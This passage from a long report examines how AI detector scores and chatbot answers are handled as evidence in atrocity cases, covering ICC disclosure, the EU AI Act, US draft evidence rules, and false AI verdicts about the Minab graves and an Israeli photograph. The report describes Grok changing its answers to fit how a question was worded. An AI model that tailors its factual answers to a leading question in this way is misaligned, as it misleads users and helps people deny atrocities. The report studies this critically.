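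The Lubanga case almost collapsed over such agreements. Shortly before the trial was due to start in June 2008, the prosecutor held about 207 items that were potentially exculpatory or relevant to preparing the defence, but could not show them to the accused or show most of them to the judges. The UN had supplied 156 of the items. The judges found that the prosecutor had routinely used Article 54(3)(e) to collect material for trial, although the provision was meant only for obtaining leads in exceptional cases. They called this "a wholesale and serious abuse" and halted the proceedings. The trial began in January 2009, after the judges gained access to the material.

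The UN had offered to explore giving the judges "elements of information" from 33 of the documents, but not the documents themselves. The judges objected that they would have to depend on the prosecution's view of what was exculpatory. A summary saying that "automated tests were broadly supportive" would likewise make judges depend on how whoever wrote it read the results.

A prosecutor who is offered a video in confidence should therefore ask about existing tests before accepting it, and agree on a form in which the defence could see the results. Often the score, tool version and error rates would not identify anyone. If the prosecutor still can't disclose an exculpatory result, Rule 83 lets the judges decide what to do at a private hearing. Judges can also let the prosecutor withhold a witness's identity until the trial starts, so protecting the person who filmed the video doesn't require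 hiding the test.

### Trade secrets and the right to test a tool

Companies may refuse to reveal how their detectors work. Singh and Devi point out that this secrecy limits peer review and may prevent a court from learning which data a company used for testing. They discuss *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending at sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court warned that judges could not base the sentence on the score alone. The case offers limited support for secret detectors because it concerned sentencing after a conviction. A detector result may help to prove that the crime took place or that the accused was there, so the defence has a stronger claim to examine the detector.

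Companies keep their detectors secret for two main reasons. A competitor could copy the detector, and a forger who had a copy could keep adjusting a fake until it passed. The second is a good reason not to publish a detector, but it doesn't justify withholding it from a defence expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

The defence often needs access to the tool more than it needs the source code. A detector's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned in training, and a lawyer would get very little from reading them. An expert who can run the exact version on several hundred files they choose can measure both error rates. The expert could also compress the disputed video again or remove a second from the end, and see whether the result changes. The defence would still need some information from the company, such as whether the disputed video was in the training data and which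 kinds of file are known to cause errors.

Rule 77 offers limited help because it covers only what the prosecutor possesses or controls, which usually excludes a model on a company's server. The prosecutor should solve this before buying the tool. The contract could require the company to preserve the version used, give the defence the same number of tests for free, and allow both sides to report the results in court. An expert appointed by the judges could examine anything the company will not show the parties. If a company refuses all of these, the prosecutor should use another tool or treat the result only as a lead.

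A right to test does little to help a defence team that can't pay for an expert, so the court may need to fund one independent test that both sides can use.

### What a UN mission can publish

UN missions have no opposing party to inspect their tests, so their public reports have to let readers do some of that checking. But missions also follow the principle of "do no harm", which the International Nuremberg Principles Academy explains as not endangering sources, investigators or the information itself. The Academy adds that no mechanism exists to make human rights investigators follow their guiding principles, so each mission has to decide for itself how much it can safely publish.

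A mission can safely publish totals in most cases. It might report that analysts ran version 3.2 of a detector on 412 videos and that the detector flagged 31. On further verification, the analysts found that 24 of those were authentic and six were fabricated, and they could not resolve the last one. They also fully verified 60 randomly chosen unflagged videos and found one fake. Readers would learn far more from figures like these, which are invented, than from the phrase "advanced forensic analysis", and the figures don't identify anybody. The mission can add the threshold, both error rates from its validation test, and how it treated inconclusive results.

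Details about a single video are riskier. The device model, the time of filming and the route by which the file reached the mission could each help to identify the person who filmed it. If the mission publishes the hash of an original file and the police later seize a phone containing a file with the same hash, they have probably found the source or someone who received the video. The hash of a copy that anyone can download reveals much less. Small totals can also identify people, for example when the report mentions one video from a village where everyone knows who was filming.

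The mission can seal the full record and publish only its hash, so that a court could later detect any change. The record should include a long random string, so that nobody can guess its contents and check the guess against the hash. The record may well be needed, since the Academy notes that people who write human rights reports may later have to testify as expert witnesses.

### The EU AI Act

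Annex III of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lists evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations or prosecutions as a "high-risk" use. This covers systems intended for use by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities, or by EU bodies supporting them. A detector sold to German prosecutors for checking videos from Syria would normally qualify. The annex also lists systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law.

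The classification depends on how the maker intends the tool to be used. A detector marketed only to newsrooms would not fall into the category, but a police force that adopts it for criminal evidence may take on the maker's duties. The Act also exempts some tools that only perform a preparatory task and pose no significant risk. A company might claim this exemption for software that sorts an archive before analysts review it, but it would have to document its reasons. The claim would be much less convincing if nobody looked at the files the software rejected.

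The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before selling it. The documentation includes the system's intended purpose and version, the origin and characteristics of its training data, the validation methods, the accuracy measures, and signed and dated test reports. The system must log events automatically, and its instructions must state its accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it. Together these cover much of the test record, but the Act doesn't give a defendant a general right to the technical documentation. The defence is more likely to obtain the instructions, because the prosecutor will have a copy. Logs usually have to be kept for only six months, and a case may last ten years, so investigators need to save their own copies.

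These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* lists law enforcement among the areas affected. Some tools may have longer. While the amendment was still a proposal, the law firm Kennedys noted in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that high-risk systems used by public authorities would have until 2 August 2030 to comply. In the original Act, that date applies to systems already on the market when the duties begin.

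EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, criticises the delay for postponing important safeguards. It welcomes the decision to keep fundamental rights impact assessments, in which public bodies and some other users consider whom a high-risk system could harm. But it warns that organisations may now refer to their data protection assessments instead, which could narrow the inquiry to privacy. For witness footage, a privacy-only assessment would leave out the risk of a false debunk, which can harm victims even if the tool handles their data perfectly.

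The Act is written mainly for national authorities and EU bodies, and it probably doesn't bind the ICC prosecutor or a UN mission directly. The prosecutor or mission can still ask companies for the same documentation when buying a tool. The Act's duties won't apply for at least a year, so until then they and national prosecutors will have to require this documentation in their contracts.

### A model disclosure form

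The form below uses the three-detector example, with invented entries. A party would attach the raw outputs and the validation report.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Item and disputed claim | Video 17; whether AI generated the scene of soldiers shooting prisoners |
| File tested | Full hash; earliest available copy, downloaded from Telegram on 12 January 2026 |
| Processing before the test | None by the examiner; earlier compression by Telegram |
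| Every tool run | Detector A 2.1, detector B 5.0 and detector C 1.4, all run locally; no others |
| Date and examiner | 4 March 2026; name, qualifications and employer |
| What the examiner knew | That the authenticity of the video was in dispute; not the other evidence |
| Settings or full prompt | Default settings; configuration files attached |
| Threshold and date fixed | 0.80 for each tool; test plan hashed and sent to the defence on 2 March 2026 |
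| Raw results | A: 0.22; B: 0.41; C: 0.88 |
| Repeat runs | Five per tool; identical scores |
| Reference files | 50 files and their scores attached |
| Validation on similar files | Each tool flagged 15 of 300 authentic night clips and 240 of 300 fakes |
| Strength of each result | Generated video compared with an unedited recording: a flag has a ratio of 16, no flag about 0.21; not combined, because the errors may not be independent |
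| Limits | The tests do not establish the place, the date, who the soldiers were or whether someone staged the scene |
| Earlier tests by others | The supplier of the video has signed a statement that it ran none |
| Information withheld | Name of the person who downloaded the video; judges' order attached |
| Defence access | Copies of all three tools supplied under a confidentiality agreement |
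| Signature | Examiner's signature, date and hash of the complete record |

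## Deciding whether an AI judgment is admitted

Once both sides have the test record, the judges must decide whether to consider the AI judgment. They could exclude it, leave it to investigators as a lead, admit it through an expert whom the other side can question, or admit it directly if tests have shown that the system is accurate. US federal courts have made the most developed attempt to write a rule for this decision. A committee of judges and lawyers has worked on it since 2023 and has drafted two rules. Draft Rule 707 covers output that everyone knows comes from an AI system, such as a detector score. Draft Rule 901(c) covers a recording that one side calls a deepfake.

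In *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, Grossman and Grimm (2025) distinguished evidence that a party admits is AI output from evidence that may secretly be AI output, and urged the committee to consider a rule for each. One dispute can involve both kinds. If a lawyer runs an AI detector on a suspicious video, the detector's score is acknowledged AI output, and the video itself may be undisclosed AI output.

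### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering the testimony must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

Judges assess reliability with the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 US Supreme Court case. Many American courts had previously used the 1923 *Frye* test, which admits a scientific method only if the relevant experts generally accept it. *Daubert* made general acceptance one of five factors, which also include the method's error rate.

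Detectors meet some of these factors better than others. Anyone with access to a detector can test it, and researchers have published studies of several. But an error rate holds only for files like those in the test, there is no agreed standard for how examiners should run a detector, and forensic specialists disagree about how far to trust the tools. The factors are flexible, so a judge could still admit a detector that does badly on one of them. For conflict footage, the hardest part of Rule 702 to satisfy may be its last requirement, that the method be reliably applied to the facts of the case. A detector with low error rates on daylight portraits may be a sound method, but running it on a compressed night video would not be a reliable way to apply it.

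Some states still use the *Frye* test, including Washington, where a judge applied it to AI-enhanced video in *Washington v. Puloka* in March 2024. Joshua Puloka was on trial for shooting three people dead outside a bar and claimed self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that an expert had sharpened with commercial AI software. The prosecution's expert testified that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, and because arguing about how the software worked could have become a trial of its own.

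The ruling in *Puloka* is not a precedent against detectors, because the software in that case added detail the phone had never recorded, and a detector does not alter the video. Still, a judge could exclude many detectors for the same reason the court gave, since examiners have not generally accepted them either. The evidence excluded in *Puloka* was the defendant's, which shows that strict admission rules do not always protect the accused.

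Rulings on a detector's output are harder to find. In papers for its May 2026 meeting, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reviewed seven recent cases involving deepfakes or claims of them, and none of the outcomes depended on a detector score. A New York court did consider a chatbot's output in *Matter of Weber* (2024), but the expert witness in that case had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation. The judge tried a similar question on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. The court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether it is admissible.

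### Exclude it, use it as a lead, or admit it

The argument for exclusion is that detection tools are not reliable enough. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article about national security trials, calls them unreliable and biased, and predicts that forgers will keep changing their methods to evade them. Jurors might also mistake a score of "86% likely to be a deepfake" for the chance that the video is fake. Lars Daniel, a digital forensic examiner whose article appears in the committee's papers, comes close to this position. He says that detectors' accuracy drops sharply on real-world files, and that in a serious dispute only an examination of the phone or camera gives a consistently reliable answer.

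But investigators rarely have the phone that filmed an atrocity. Its owner may have fled, died or lost it at a checkpoint. A ban would also exclude well-tested detectors along with useless ones, and could prevent a defendant from showing that a video is probably fake. According to the draft minutes, nobody at the committee's May meeting asked for a ban.

A milder option is to use AI judgments only as leads, so that a mistake wastes investigators' time rather than risking a wrongful conviction or acquittal. Daniel takes this view of pictures in which software has guessed at a blurred face, which may help investigators look for someone but which he would not treat as evidence of identity. The criticisms in *Deepfakes in Court* would support the same limit for detectors.

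Under this option, investigators could still drop a video because of a flag they treat only as a lead, and the judges would never see it. A strict rule would also be awkward for the defence, because a prosecutor might have to disclose that a detector had flagged the main video, but the defence could not put that result before the judges.

Some commenters on Rule 707 support the third option, requiring an expert. Nicole Owens, who runs the federal defender's office in Idaho, told the committee that prosecutors increasingly introduce AI output through police officers or case agents who cannot explain how the system reached it. A lawyer can ask an expert whether the detector has been tested on night footage and whether a filter could have caused the flag, but an officer who only uploaded the file could not answer those questions.

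But experts are expensive, and some can add little. If nobody can explain why a model gave a video a score of 0.88, the expert may have only the error rates to offer, and their confidence could make a weak result sound strong. Still, if nobody has tested the detector on similar files, an expert can be made to admit it.

Other commenters would admit the output directly if unbiased tests showed that the system was accurate. This would help parties who can't afford an expert, and it makes sense for routine technology. Courts don't hear from a cartographer when someone measures a distance on Google Maps. Some commenters also expected that AI systems might one day validate themselves, making a strict expert requirement outdated.

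The US Department of Justice's letter opposing Rule 707 contains a good reply to this. The Department argued that a "general" validation of forensic software, such as one by a university, is meaningless because it doesn't show that the software works in a particular laboratory, with its own staff and purposes. The Department was defending laboratories' right to validate their own tools, but if it is right, a detector's good result on a public benchmark can't justify admitting its judgment on a video from Sudan. "Meaningless" is too strong, since a poor benchmark result is a useful warning. But the Department is right that somebody has to test the tool under the conditions in which it will be used.

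### Draft Rule 707

Rule 707 would fill a gap in Rule 702, which applies when an expert testifies. If a party presents a machine's conclusion directly, or through someone who only operated the machine, Rule 702 may not apply. The version the committee published for comment in August 2025 therefore applied Rule 702's four conditions to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

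Of the 59 written comments submitted by the February 2026 deadline, three supported proposed Rule 707 without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it, according to the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation praised the aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries but warned that the text would let more of it in, according to *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (WLF, 2026), a summary of its comment. Several critics similarly worried that a rule on how to admit AI output without an expert would give parties a way to do so.

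Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department said that parties might offer AI evidence without an expert in future, and that judges could deal with it under existing rules. Owens replied that this was already happening, but that trial judges often decide these questions without a written opinion. Her explanation is plausible, so a shortage of reported cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. But it also leaves no way to tell how common the problem is.

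At the May meeting, the committee considered three revised versions. One required an expert to establish that the system was reliable. Another also required an expert at the trial, so that the other side would have someone to cross-examine. Members preferred a compromise, which "ordinarily" requires an expert but lets the judge rely on other proof "in exceptional circumstances". It also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires reasonable notice to the other side.

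The explanatory note also became stricter about cases where nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result. In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), published that December, the proponent could overcome this by showing how the system was trained and proving, for example with validation studies, that it made few errors. By May, the proponent had to show the training "through an expert".

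The revised note suggests what a judge should ask about an AI system:

- whether its training data represent the people or situations in the case
- whether anyone has validated it in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records it keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce its output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it and the other side can get access to it
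- whether the other side knows enough about how it works.

A detector appears to fall within the draft's definition of AI, which includes machine-based systems that make predictions. For a massacre video, a party would have trouble answering the question about similar circumstances with most of the detector results in published tests.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

Rule 901 requires much less to authenticate a recording than Rule 702 requires to admit expert opinion. The proponent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the proponent says it is. In a 2026 federal case in Virginia, *Burnley v. Valentin*, the defendant said an audio recording was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and found the recording authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, objects that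 a good voice clone would fool that kind of witness.

Under draft Rule 901(c), a challenger who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item would first have to present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". The proponent would then have to meet a higher standard than usual, by persuading the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises a voice would not normally be enough. If the judge admitted the item, the challenger could still tell the jury that it was fake.

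Without such a rule, two state courts handled these claims very differently in 2026. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa man accused of sexual abuse said that a video of the abuse might be a deepfake. The appeal court upheld the video's admission because he had no evidence that it was fake. In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court decided by four votes to three that videos appearing to show child abuse had not been authenticated. The videos showed the actual home, but the majority thought this proved little because deepfakes often use real places. The dissenters objected that anyone could now oppose a video by saying "deepfake", and the party offering it would have to disprove the claim.

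The New York majority's reasoning should concern atrocity investigators, who often authenticate videos by matching the buildings and hills in them to a real place. They can't dismiss it entirely, because a forger could put invented soldiers into a real street, and geolocation alone would not reveal the deception. The match is much more persuasive when the video also shows something the forger was unlikely to know about, such as damage that appears on a satellite image released later. But the majority went too far if, as the dissenters said, it demanded expert proof when nobody had offered evidence of fabrication.

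### Mendones and the judges' survey

Courts have already received deepfakes as evidence. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, self-represented plaintiffs submitted videos that supposedly showed a witness speaking. Heaton, Cleary and Navin describe in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* how Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness's face hardly moved and some of her mannerisms seemed to repeat. The judge compared the videos with another recording of the same woman and found differences in her accent, pauses and gestures. One video's metadata named an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account required features that only much newer iPhones have.

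Kolakowski dismissed the case on 9 September 2025. The plaintiffs objected that she had not proved the videos were AI-generated, and on 6 November she refused to reconsider, according to Futurism's *Burden of Spoof*. Her published reasons rely on comparison and close observation rather than a detector, which worked because the fakes were bad. She still suspected other items but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to determine whether they were authentic.

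The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed judges in January 2026 to find out how common such disputes are, and 931 (45%) responded. Only 15 said that someone in their court had challenged a recording as a deepfake, and ten of them had seen it happen once. Among judges with no such experience, 82% would want the challenger to show something before they looked into the claim, and 55% favoured changing the rules, compared with five of the 15 judges with experience.

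The survey is good evidence that deepfake challenges were rare in federal courts, but it doesn't measure how many deepfakes went undetected, because a fake that nobody noticed would not have been challenged. One respondent described an informant who gave the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The docket of that person's case contained no ruling on authenticity, and the details became known only when the informant was sentenced. The survey also covered only federal judges, and *Mendones*, *Amyda* and *M.S.* were all state court cases.

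### The debate in May and what happened next

The committee agreed more on the wording of Rule 901(c) than on whether it was needed. Furman argued that deepfakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and likely to have a strong effect on a jury. Other members answered that judges have always dealt with forgeries and that submitting a fake is already a crime. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department feared that the rule would encourage defendants to claim that recordings were deepfakes, which would delay trials and force prosecutors to hire experts.

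Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, also thinks the existing rules are adequate. Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026) summarises a talk in which she pointed out that courts were dealing with faked photographs as early as the 1860s. She knew of no lawyer who had knowingly submitted a deepfake, which she attributed partly to lawyers' duty not to offer false evidence. Her main worry was that jurors who come to expect provenance credentials may distrust people who film with ordinary phones instead of $9,000 cameras. Most witnesses to atrocities would be using ordinary phones.

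Pfefferkorn's argument is stronger for American trials than for atrocity cases, because a lawyer who submits a fake in a federal court risks losing the right to practise. An armed group risks much less by posting a fake online, where an honest prosecutor may later download it.

In May, the committee decided against publishing either draft and planned to consult technologists and trial lawyers in the autumn. In June, both drafts went to the Standing Committee, which oversees changes to the federal rules, for information only. Furman had told members that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 2028 even if they published it that summer, and that waiting would add another year.

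PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May* lists the autumn meeting for 15 October in Boston. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to establish whether recordings are genuine. OpenAI's warning is a strong argument against relying on a detector's result of "no sign of AI", but a detected watermark is still useful evidence.

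By early November, judicial officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The article attributes this to concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI. The Standing Committee is due to meet again on 5 January 2027. Both rules remain drafts, and no American court has to follow either.

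### Testing the draft on a massacre video

Draft Rule 901(c) does not specify whether a detector score or a chatbot's answer would be enough to make a judge look into a claim of fabrication. Rule 707 might not settle this either, because its title refers to evidence "presented at trial" and the judge would usually consider the claim before trial.

Suppose survivors of a massacre sue a former commander in an American court. Their main exhibit is a 40-second video of soldiers shooting prisoners, which an anonymous account posted on Telegram. The commander's lawyer objects that AI can now produce videos like this. The objection should fail because it applies equally to every video.

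The lawyer then submits a screenshot in which a chatbot calls the video AI-generated. This should fail too, because chatbots have called authentic news photographs AI-generated. Anyone can also get such an answer for free in a minute, and can keep asking chatbots until one gives it. If that were enough to challenge a video, the survivors would have to prove the authenticity of every video they offered, and each challenge could require an expert.

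A chatbot's answer would be no better as evidence that the video is real. The committee's papers include a NewsGuard test of chatbots on fake videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, with the visible watermark removed. Grok failed to identify 95% of them as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%.

A detector score of 0.88 with no error rates should fail because it gives too little information. If an expert supplies the rates, the answer depends on the footage. In the archive example, a flag from the illustrative detector has a likelihood ratio of 16 on clear footage and 3 on dark, compressed footage. If the other evidence leaves a 10% chance that the video is fake, a flag on clear footage raises that chance to 64%. A reasonable person could then find that the video was fabricated, so the judge should look into it. On dark, compressed footage, a flag raises the chance only to 25%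 and shouldn't be enough by itself.

The survivors could still win the inquiry over the clear video. If they find a second recording from another position, and an expert shows that such a recording is ten times more likely to exist if the first video is authentic, the chance that the first is fake falls from 64% to about 15%. That is well under the judge's limit for admitting it. If they find nothing, the judge might exclude a real video because the AI wrongly flagged it as fake. A low bar for challenging videos is therefore most dangerous to people who have nothing else to corroborate theirs.

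Evidence about this video would be a better reason for an inquiry than a score. The lawyer might produce an earlier clip of the same street from which someone had copied the background, or point out that a soldier's rifle changes shape between frames. At the May meeting, Furman suggested that a defendant might also succeed with a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video. Capra replied that a judge would have to find the statement sufficient. The commander's statement should not be sufficient, because it could be true and the video could still show a real massacre by other soldiers.

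Shapiro asked how a challenger could ever meet a threshold this high if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that circumstances can reveal a fake, such as which device it came from or whether it fits with the genuine files around it. That helps when someone has the device, but it helps less with an anonymous video on Telegram, so a skilful forgery might never face an inquiry under the draft. Judges can reduce that risk by giving little weight to a video with no known source, even when nobody can show that it is fake.

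### What carries over to the ICC

Much of the American debate is about protecting juries, and the ICC has no juries. Its judges assess evidence freely and often decide on admissibility only in the final judgment. Excluding a detector score would achieve less there, because the judges who excluded it would already have seen it. They can protect the trial better by explaining in writing how much weight they gave the score and why. The Rule 707 note suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. ICC judges could benefit from the same warning, since legal training does not cover how to interpret a detector score.

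The note's questions about training data, similar conditions, reproducibility and access would work equally well in The Hague, as would the preference for an expert. If ICC judges receive a score on its own, they could ask the party to call the examiner, or appoint an expert themselves. A chatbot's opinion should remain a lead. Admitting a tool's output directly is harder to justify until someone has tested the tool on footage like that in the case. Even then, the judges would need someone to explain whether the test files were similar enough.

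The ICC could also adopt the principle that a bare claim of "deepfake" does not require an answer. The judges in *Yekatom and Ngaïssona* already took that approach to unsupported claims of tampering. The court would need to apply the principle carefully to the accused, who does not have to prove that a video is fake. A defence team without money for an expert might be unable to support even a justified suspicion, so the court should have the video tested before rejecting the claim.

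Draft Rule 901(c) would require a recording to be "more likely than not authentic", a standard that should carry over only as a test for admission. A video with a 49% chance of being fake could meet it. The ICC would still need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, so judges who admitted such a video could not treat its authenticity as settled.

Notice matters more at the ICC than in an American court because ICC judges may not rule on a video for years. A party that plans to rely on an AI judgment should give notice before the trial, and the judges should say early whether they consider the tool's testing adequate, even if they rule on the video later.

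## How a wrong AI verdict helps deny an atrocity

A court that receives a detector score can ask for error rates and question an expert, but people on social media who see a chatbot's answer about a photograph usually have only that answer. A wrong answer can spread for days before anyone checks it, as happened after a missile strike on a school in Iran in February 2026.

### The graves in Minab

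On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Early reports put the death toll at about 150 to 175. In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Trump Still Won't Admit the US Is Responsible*).

Two days after the strike, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of the victims' graves on X. It shows freshly dug graves in rows of 20, with dozens more plots marked out on the ground. Gemini wrongly identified the picture as disaster imagery from Turkey, and Grok wrongly placed it in Indonesia, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, an entry based on The Guardian's *A photo of Iran's bombed schoolgirl graveyard went viral* (2026).

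The two chatbots' answers contradicted each other, so anyone who had asked both would have known that at least one was wrong, without looking at a satellite image. Asking the same chatbot twice could also have exposed a problem. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, reports that Grok placed the graves in Jakarta in some replies and gave a different explanation in others. Grok also identified videos of the bombed school as footage of a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan.

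Alex Mahadevan, who runs a digital media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the wording of the question. Asking in another language can therefore change the answer. When users asked in English about an AI-generated video of missiles falling on a city, Grok described it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but in Arabic it linked the same video to Gaza. A person who asks "Isn't this Indonesia?" may get agreement for the same reason, and anyone who later sees only the answer won't know how the question influenced it.

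Researchers established the location by comparing the photograph with satellite imagery and other pictures. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking organisation, published its own comparison. Its reverse image search led back to Araghchi's post. It also found the photograph on Reuters' website, but Reuters credited it to an Iranian government media department and an Iranian news agency, so that copy was not independent confirmation. Alt News then matched another picture of the burial site, posted by Iran's embassy in India, to the Minab cemetery on Google Maps. The match was much better evidence because it did not depend on trusting the Iranian government.

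The match refuted the claims about Turkey and Indonesia, but it could not show who had fired the missiles or who would be buried in the graves. Araghchi had written that the graves were for more than 160 girls. By the prosecutor's later count, 120 pupils died, 73 of them boys. The photograph was an authentic picture of graves in Minab, but Araghchi's caption was apparently wrong about the victims. A careful investigator can accept the photograph and correct the caption, but someone who wants to dismiss the strike can use the caption's error to discredit the photograph.

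### Who spread the doubts

The photograph became part of a political argument in India. Supriya Shrinate, a spokesperson for the opposition Congress party, shared it on 3 March. Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer and influencer who supports the governing BJP, replied that it was "of Indonesia during Covid". The next day Jha made the same claim about a second photograph of the cemetery, which a journalist had posted. By the time Alt News wrote its correction, the first reply had more than 600,000 views and over 3,000 reposts.

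Jha's posts gave no source. The claim may have come from Grok, from somebody else who had asked Grok, or from an ordinary mistake about similar pictures of pandemic burials. Grok could also have taken the claim from Jha, since it can draw on posts on X. So it is safer to say that Grok and Jha spread the same error than that either got it from the other.

Some opponents of the Iranian government living abroad made a different accusation, that the photograph was AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes this as a reversal of roles, because Iran's rulers have long dismissed evidence of their own violence as foreign fabrication. The opponents had good reason to distrust a minister of that government and to check the picture, but the minister's record could not establish whether a camera had taken it.

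The photograph of the graves could not be both a real picture of Jakarta and an AI-generated image, but both accusations led to the conclusion that the graves were not in Minab. Someone who had seen both might remember only that the photograph was "disputed". A viral post made a similar claim about the school itself, saying that the video of the bombed building came from Peshawar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) corrected this on 4 March, noting that footage of the 2014 attack there looks entirely different.

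Pictures that really were fake made the authentic ones harder to defend. Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated image of a child's bloodstained backpack and linked it to the strike. Mahsa Alimardani, who works on technology threats at WITNESS, told PolitiFact that the government had illustrated real deaths with fabricated pictures, and that exposing those pictures helped people who denied the bombing. Some people who sympathised with the victims also shared fakes. They included the British MP Zarah Sultana, who shared an AI-generated picture connected with the strike, although the earliest account that Full Fact could find had openly described it as AI-generated. Full Fact pointed out that the picture did not match the images of graves released by Iranian state media, but a reader who learns that "the Minab picture is fake" may not distinguish it from the authentic ones.

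### Trump and the missile fragments

The question of who fired the missiles led to another claim about AI. In March, President Donald Trump said that Iran was responsible. Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026) reported in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* that researchers and journalists had found evidence that a Tomahawk missile hit the area around the school, and that the United States was the only country in the war with Tomahawks. In May, Trump called the Tomahawk "very generic" and falsely said that Iran had some too. On 24 June, he said it might never be known who was at fault.

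In a White House interview on 14 July, Trey Yingst of Fox News asked Trump about photographs of Tomahawk remnants at the school. Trump suggested that they could be AI-generated and said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened, according to a transcript from Senate Democrats (2026). Democratic senators had just called for the release of the military's investigation. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*, notes that Trump would not say whether it would ever be released.

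By then his own military had evidence about who was at fault. Reuters had reported in March that an initial internal inquiry found US forces likely responsible (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*). The Pentagon then moved the inquiry to a higher level without acknowledging any findings. According to DeCamp, officials later told several news organisations that the investigation had blamed the United States and traced the error to old intelligence. CNN's sources said that US military officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

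Outside researchers had video as well as photographs of fragments. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks from images and other data, worked with Sky News on videos from the day and found that a second wave of missiles hit the neighbourhood while families and rescuers were still there. Samaneh Moafi, the group's assistant director of research, said in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be "AI"* (2026) that the outline of a Tomahawk is visible in the footage of that second wave. Even if every photograph of a fragment were fake, that would not explain this footage or the military's own finding.

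Trump did not cite a detector or a chatbot, and no evidence links his remark to the wrong answers about the graves. The remark resembles the Cameroonian minister's "fake news" denial of 2018, except that AI now offers a more plausible explanation of how the evidence could have been faked. A tool's false verdict and a vague suggestion of fakery can reinforce each other, but they call for different replies. Investigators can retest the verdict, but they can't test a suggestion that pictures "could be" AI until somebody says which picture and why.

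### A burned body in Israel

Wrongly labelling a real photograph as AI-generated can also help people who deny crimes against Israelis. On 12 October 2023, five days after the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel, the Israeli government released photographs that it said showed babies killed by Hamas. One showed a small, burned body. AI or Not, a free public detector, labelled it AI-generated. Jackson Hinkle, an American commentator hostile to Israel, posted the detector's result on X, where it reached millions of people.

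A user of the message board 4chan also made a version with a puppy in place of the body. Other people passed this off as the original and claimed that someone had used it to fake the corpse, which seemed to confirm the detector's verdict.

Two days after the photographs came out, the technology news site 404 Media reported that the forensic expert Hany Farid had found no sign of AI generation. Farid pointed to the straight lines and consistent shadows, which image generators of the time often got wrong. His analysis was a good answer to the detector's result, but it did not establish the victim's identity or cause of death. Those would need other evidence, such as the records of the people who recovered and examined the body.

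In a later NewsGuard test, the detector AI or Not wrongly flagged one of 15 authentic war photographs as AI-generated. At that rate, it would flag about 67 of every 1,000. Someone who wanted to deny an atrocity could run many real photographs through even a fairly good detector and publish only the results that flagged them as fake.

### A starving girl in Gaza

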